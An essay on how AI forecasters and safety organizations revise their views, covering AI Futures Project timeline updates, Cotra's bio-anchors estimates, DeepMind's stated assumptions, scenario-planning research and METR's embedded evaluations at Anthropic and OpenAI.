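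In 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for the "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

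*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) records that by August he had moved the date to November 2027. The group stopped relying only on the time horizon, because nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer. It added two other methods of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, and the group became somewhat more confident.

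Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic contradicted the improved model. The forecasters calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, about five months ahead of the original scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all the group's forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave AGI, as they define it, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

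Lifland and colleagues were right to make a large change after such a surprise, but the size of the change is harder to justify. One of their methods reused the model that had just failed, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and gave a median of February 2027. Those futures come from the far edge of the model's range, where errors in its assumptions matter most. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR wouldn't have been surprised if total progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they couldn't settle on why their model had been wrong.

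Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast their work was going. Forecasters did have a good reason to wait, because a company about to sell shares might announce rapid progress whether or not it was happening. That made METR's word stronger evidence than Anthropic's. But METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration either, which suggests that forecasters had discounted the companies' statements too heavily.

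All these revisions concern dates. The November post also argues that companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, a claim that matters at least as much to the threat model. That claim has no median or published history of revisions, so readers can't tell whether the group's confidence in it has changed.

### Cotra's estimates since 2020

Cotra's forecasts have moved more consistently in one direction. In a 2020 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides. She then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

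In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. The first change triples the odds, as would evidence three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 than if it wasn't. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress in AI and the possibility that developers might be able to train a sufficiently capable system on short tasks, which takes less computing. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the change came from the definition rather than the evidence.

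Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 report with foreseeing the AI boom and being right in most of the disputes it provoked, although its headline date no longer looks plausible. Its biggest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task and assumed a gain of about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes the same amount of computing 3.7 times as useful, and the second makes it 243 times as useful. One wrong number can put a soundly structured forecast off by decades, but Cotra had published her estimate, so critics could find the error.

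After seven weeks, Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. By then Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra also began to doubt that the measure would stay meaningful, because a month-long project can usually be split into shorter pieces that a team of agents could share. In November METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about a week of human work, but it used a harder set of tasks, so this doesn't show whether her new guess was right.

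Cotra moved toward earlier dates or faster progress in each of these revisions. Lifland did the same five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, and his median fell from 2060 to 2031. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. A few revisions in the same direction could be chance, and these forecasters all saw the same surprising decade, but the pattern suggests that even people who revise often were moving too little each time. Kokotajlo's dates don't fit this pattern, since they moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026.

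### Assumptions on paper and dates for giving up

A list of assumptions can cover a whole plan, whereas a forecast tests one number at a time. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan lists five assumptions: developers will keep using roughly today's methods, AI won't stop at human ability, nobody knows how soon very capable AI will arrive, AI could speed up its own development, and its abilities won't jump far ahead of the computing and research effort that go into them.

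This makes the plan easier to criticize, because a reader can challenge one assumption and see which parts depend on it. But the assumptions are broad. The last one allows very fast progress as long as computing and effort also grow fast, so METR's finding that progress had doubled doesn't refute it. DeepMind could make this assumption easier to test by specifying how large a gain from how small an increase in computing would count as a jump.

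Valentine proposed that people reconsider their fear of AI if 2028 feels much like 2025. The proposal has a date but no clear test. Someone could fix this now by naming three or four measures of harm or misbehaviour and the values that would count as "basically the same".

Anthropic has said that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the wording as imprecise and puts the chance at about 6% under a stricter definition. If Anthropic had meant a 50% chance under that definition, such an AI arriving on time would favour Anthropic's view of AI over the skeptical one by a factor of about 8, while its not arriving would favour the skeptical view by a factor of only about 1.9. The result will be known within months, which is rare in this field,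 but it would test Anthropic's forecast only if Anthropic accepted Redwood's definition.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) tried to make a threat model checkable. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

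These predictions describe how harm would happen, which timeline forecasts leave out. Their weakness is that nobody can score them until an attack occurs. Years without an attack would not rule any of them out, and safety organizations have to decide what to work on in the meantime. If an attack does occur, investigators can compare it with predictions made beforehand instead of relying on hindsight.

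### Practising with several futures

In scenario planning, people imagine several different futures for their industry and consider how their strategy would do in each, without making a prediction. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested this in a laboratory with a multi-round business game in which a strategy that had worked stopped working and players had to change to succeed. Players who first imagined several futures were more likely to come to believe in a new strategy, and those who believed in it were more likely to switch.

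The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. A safety organization with growing funds and a respected research agenda is in a similar position, so the method may be weakest where people would most like to use it. The game was also designed so that switching was the right choice. A safety organization doesn't know whether switching is right, and an exercise that makes people readier to switch would also make them readier to abandon a sound threat model.

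In Hodgkinson and George Wright's earlier case study, a scenario exercise frightened managers into avoiding a decision. The laboratory players had much less at stake, which may be one reason the exercise worked on them. AI safety researchers often write scenarios, but they usually describe one frightening future in great detail, as in *AI 2027*. Imagining one future vividly tends to make it seem more likely, whereas the players had to consider several. To copy the experiment, a safety team would have to include a future in which its main fear proved mistaken, and work out what it would then do with its staff.

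### Evaluators inside the companies

All the procedures so far depend on evidence that someone is willing to share, and a few companies hold the most relevant evidence about advanced AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. The company compared them to examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

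OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had reportedly discussed buying or working with Goodfire, so Goodfire is less independent than the other three. None of these groups has the legal power of a bank examiner, so a company that dislikes their findings can change the terms for the next report.

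*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a November study in which METR used its access to Anthropic to track a combined score on many tests. The score had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and rose by about 29 points a year afterwards. Depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the study omits the evidence for this.

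Forecasters trusted METR anyway, and its study was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its dates in November. The study also led many others to reconsider theirs. Forecasters changed their views more after a few days of reading METR's findings than tournament participants had in 2022 after four months of paid argument. This suggests that people who seem stubborn may not have received much evidence, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because METR brought new facts about the near future, while the tournament's participants were mostly arguing about the distant future from facts that everyone had.

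### From changed numbers to changed work

| Procedure | Claims with a date and a clear test | Did beliefs change? | Did an organization's work change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Yes, on near-term questions | Little during the tournament | No known case |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, on questions due by 2030 | Slightly | No known case |
| Published timelines | Yes | Often, sometimes by years | Mainly the forecasting methods |
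| Written assumptions and stopping dates | Seldom both together | No known case | No known case |
| Scenario planning | No | Yes, in a laboratory game | Only within the game |
| Embedded evaluators | Sometimes | Yes, among forecasters | Possibly at Anthropic |

The procedures that produce the clearest claims have mostly changed numerical estimates. The Anthropic entry is uncertain because nobody outside the company knows whether METR's study prompted it to announce that it had met its threshold for automated research. If so, the study had consequences because Anthropic had already promised what it would do at that threshold. Nobody had made a similar promise based on the tournament's results or Kokotajlo's median.

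Individuals sometimes act on their forecasts. In February 2024 Kokotajlo explained that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%. It is harder to tell whether organizations act on theirs. Critics have complained that Open Philanthropy relied too heavily on Cotra's 2020 report in its decisions. If they are right, the forecast shaped a great deal of work, and so did an error in one of its growth rates.

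The AI Futures Project released a policy plan in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The November forecast made the group's call for a pause more urgent, but the group had already been working on ways to slow AI down when it thought there was more time.

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should be ready for superintelligence in 2027 and have a fallback if it takes longer. An organization with such a plan could move its median forecast by two years and rightly keep doing the same work. An organization that needs five more years to finish its research can't rightly continue unchanged after such a shift, and a published date is useful to it only if someone there has the authority to stop the research when the date moves.
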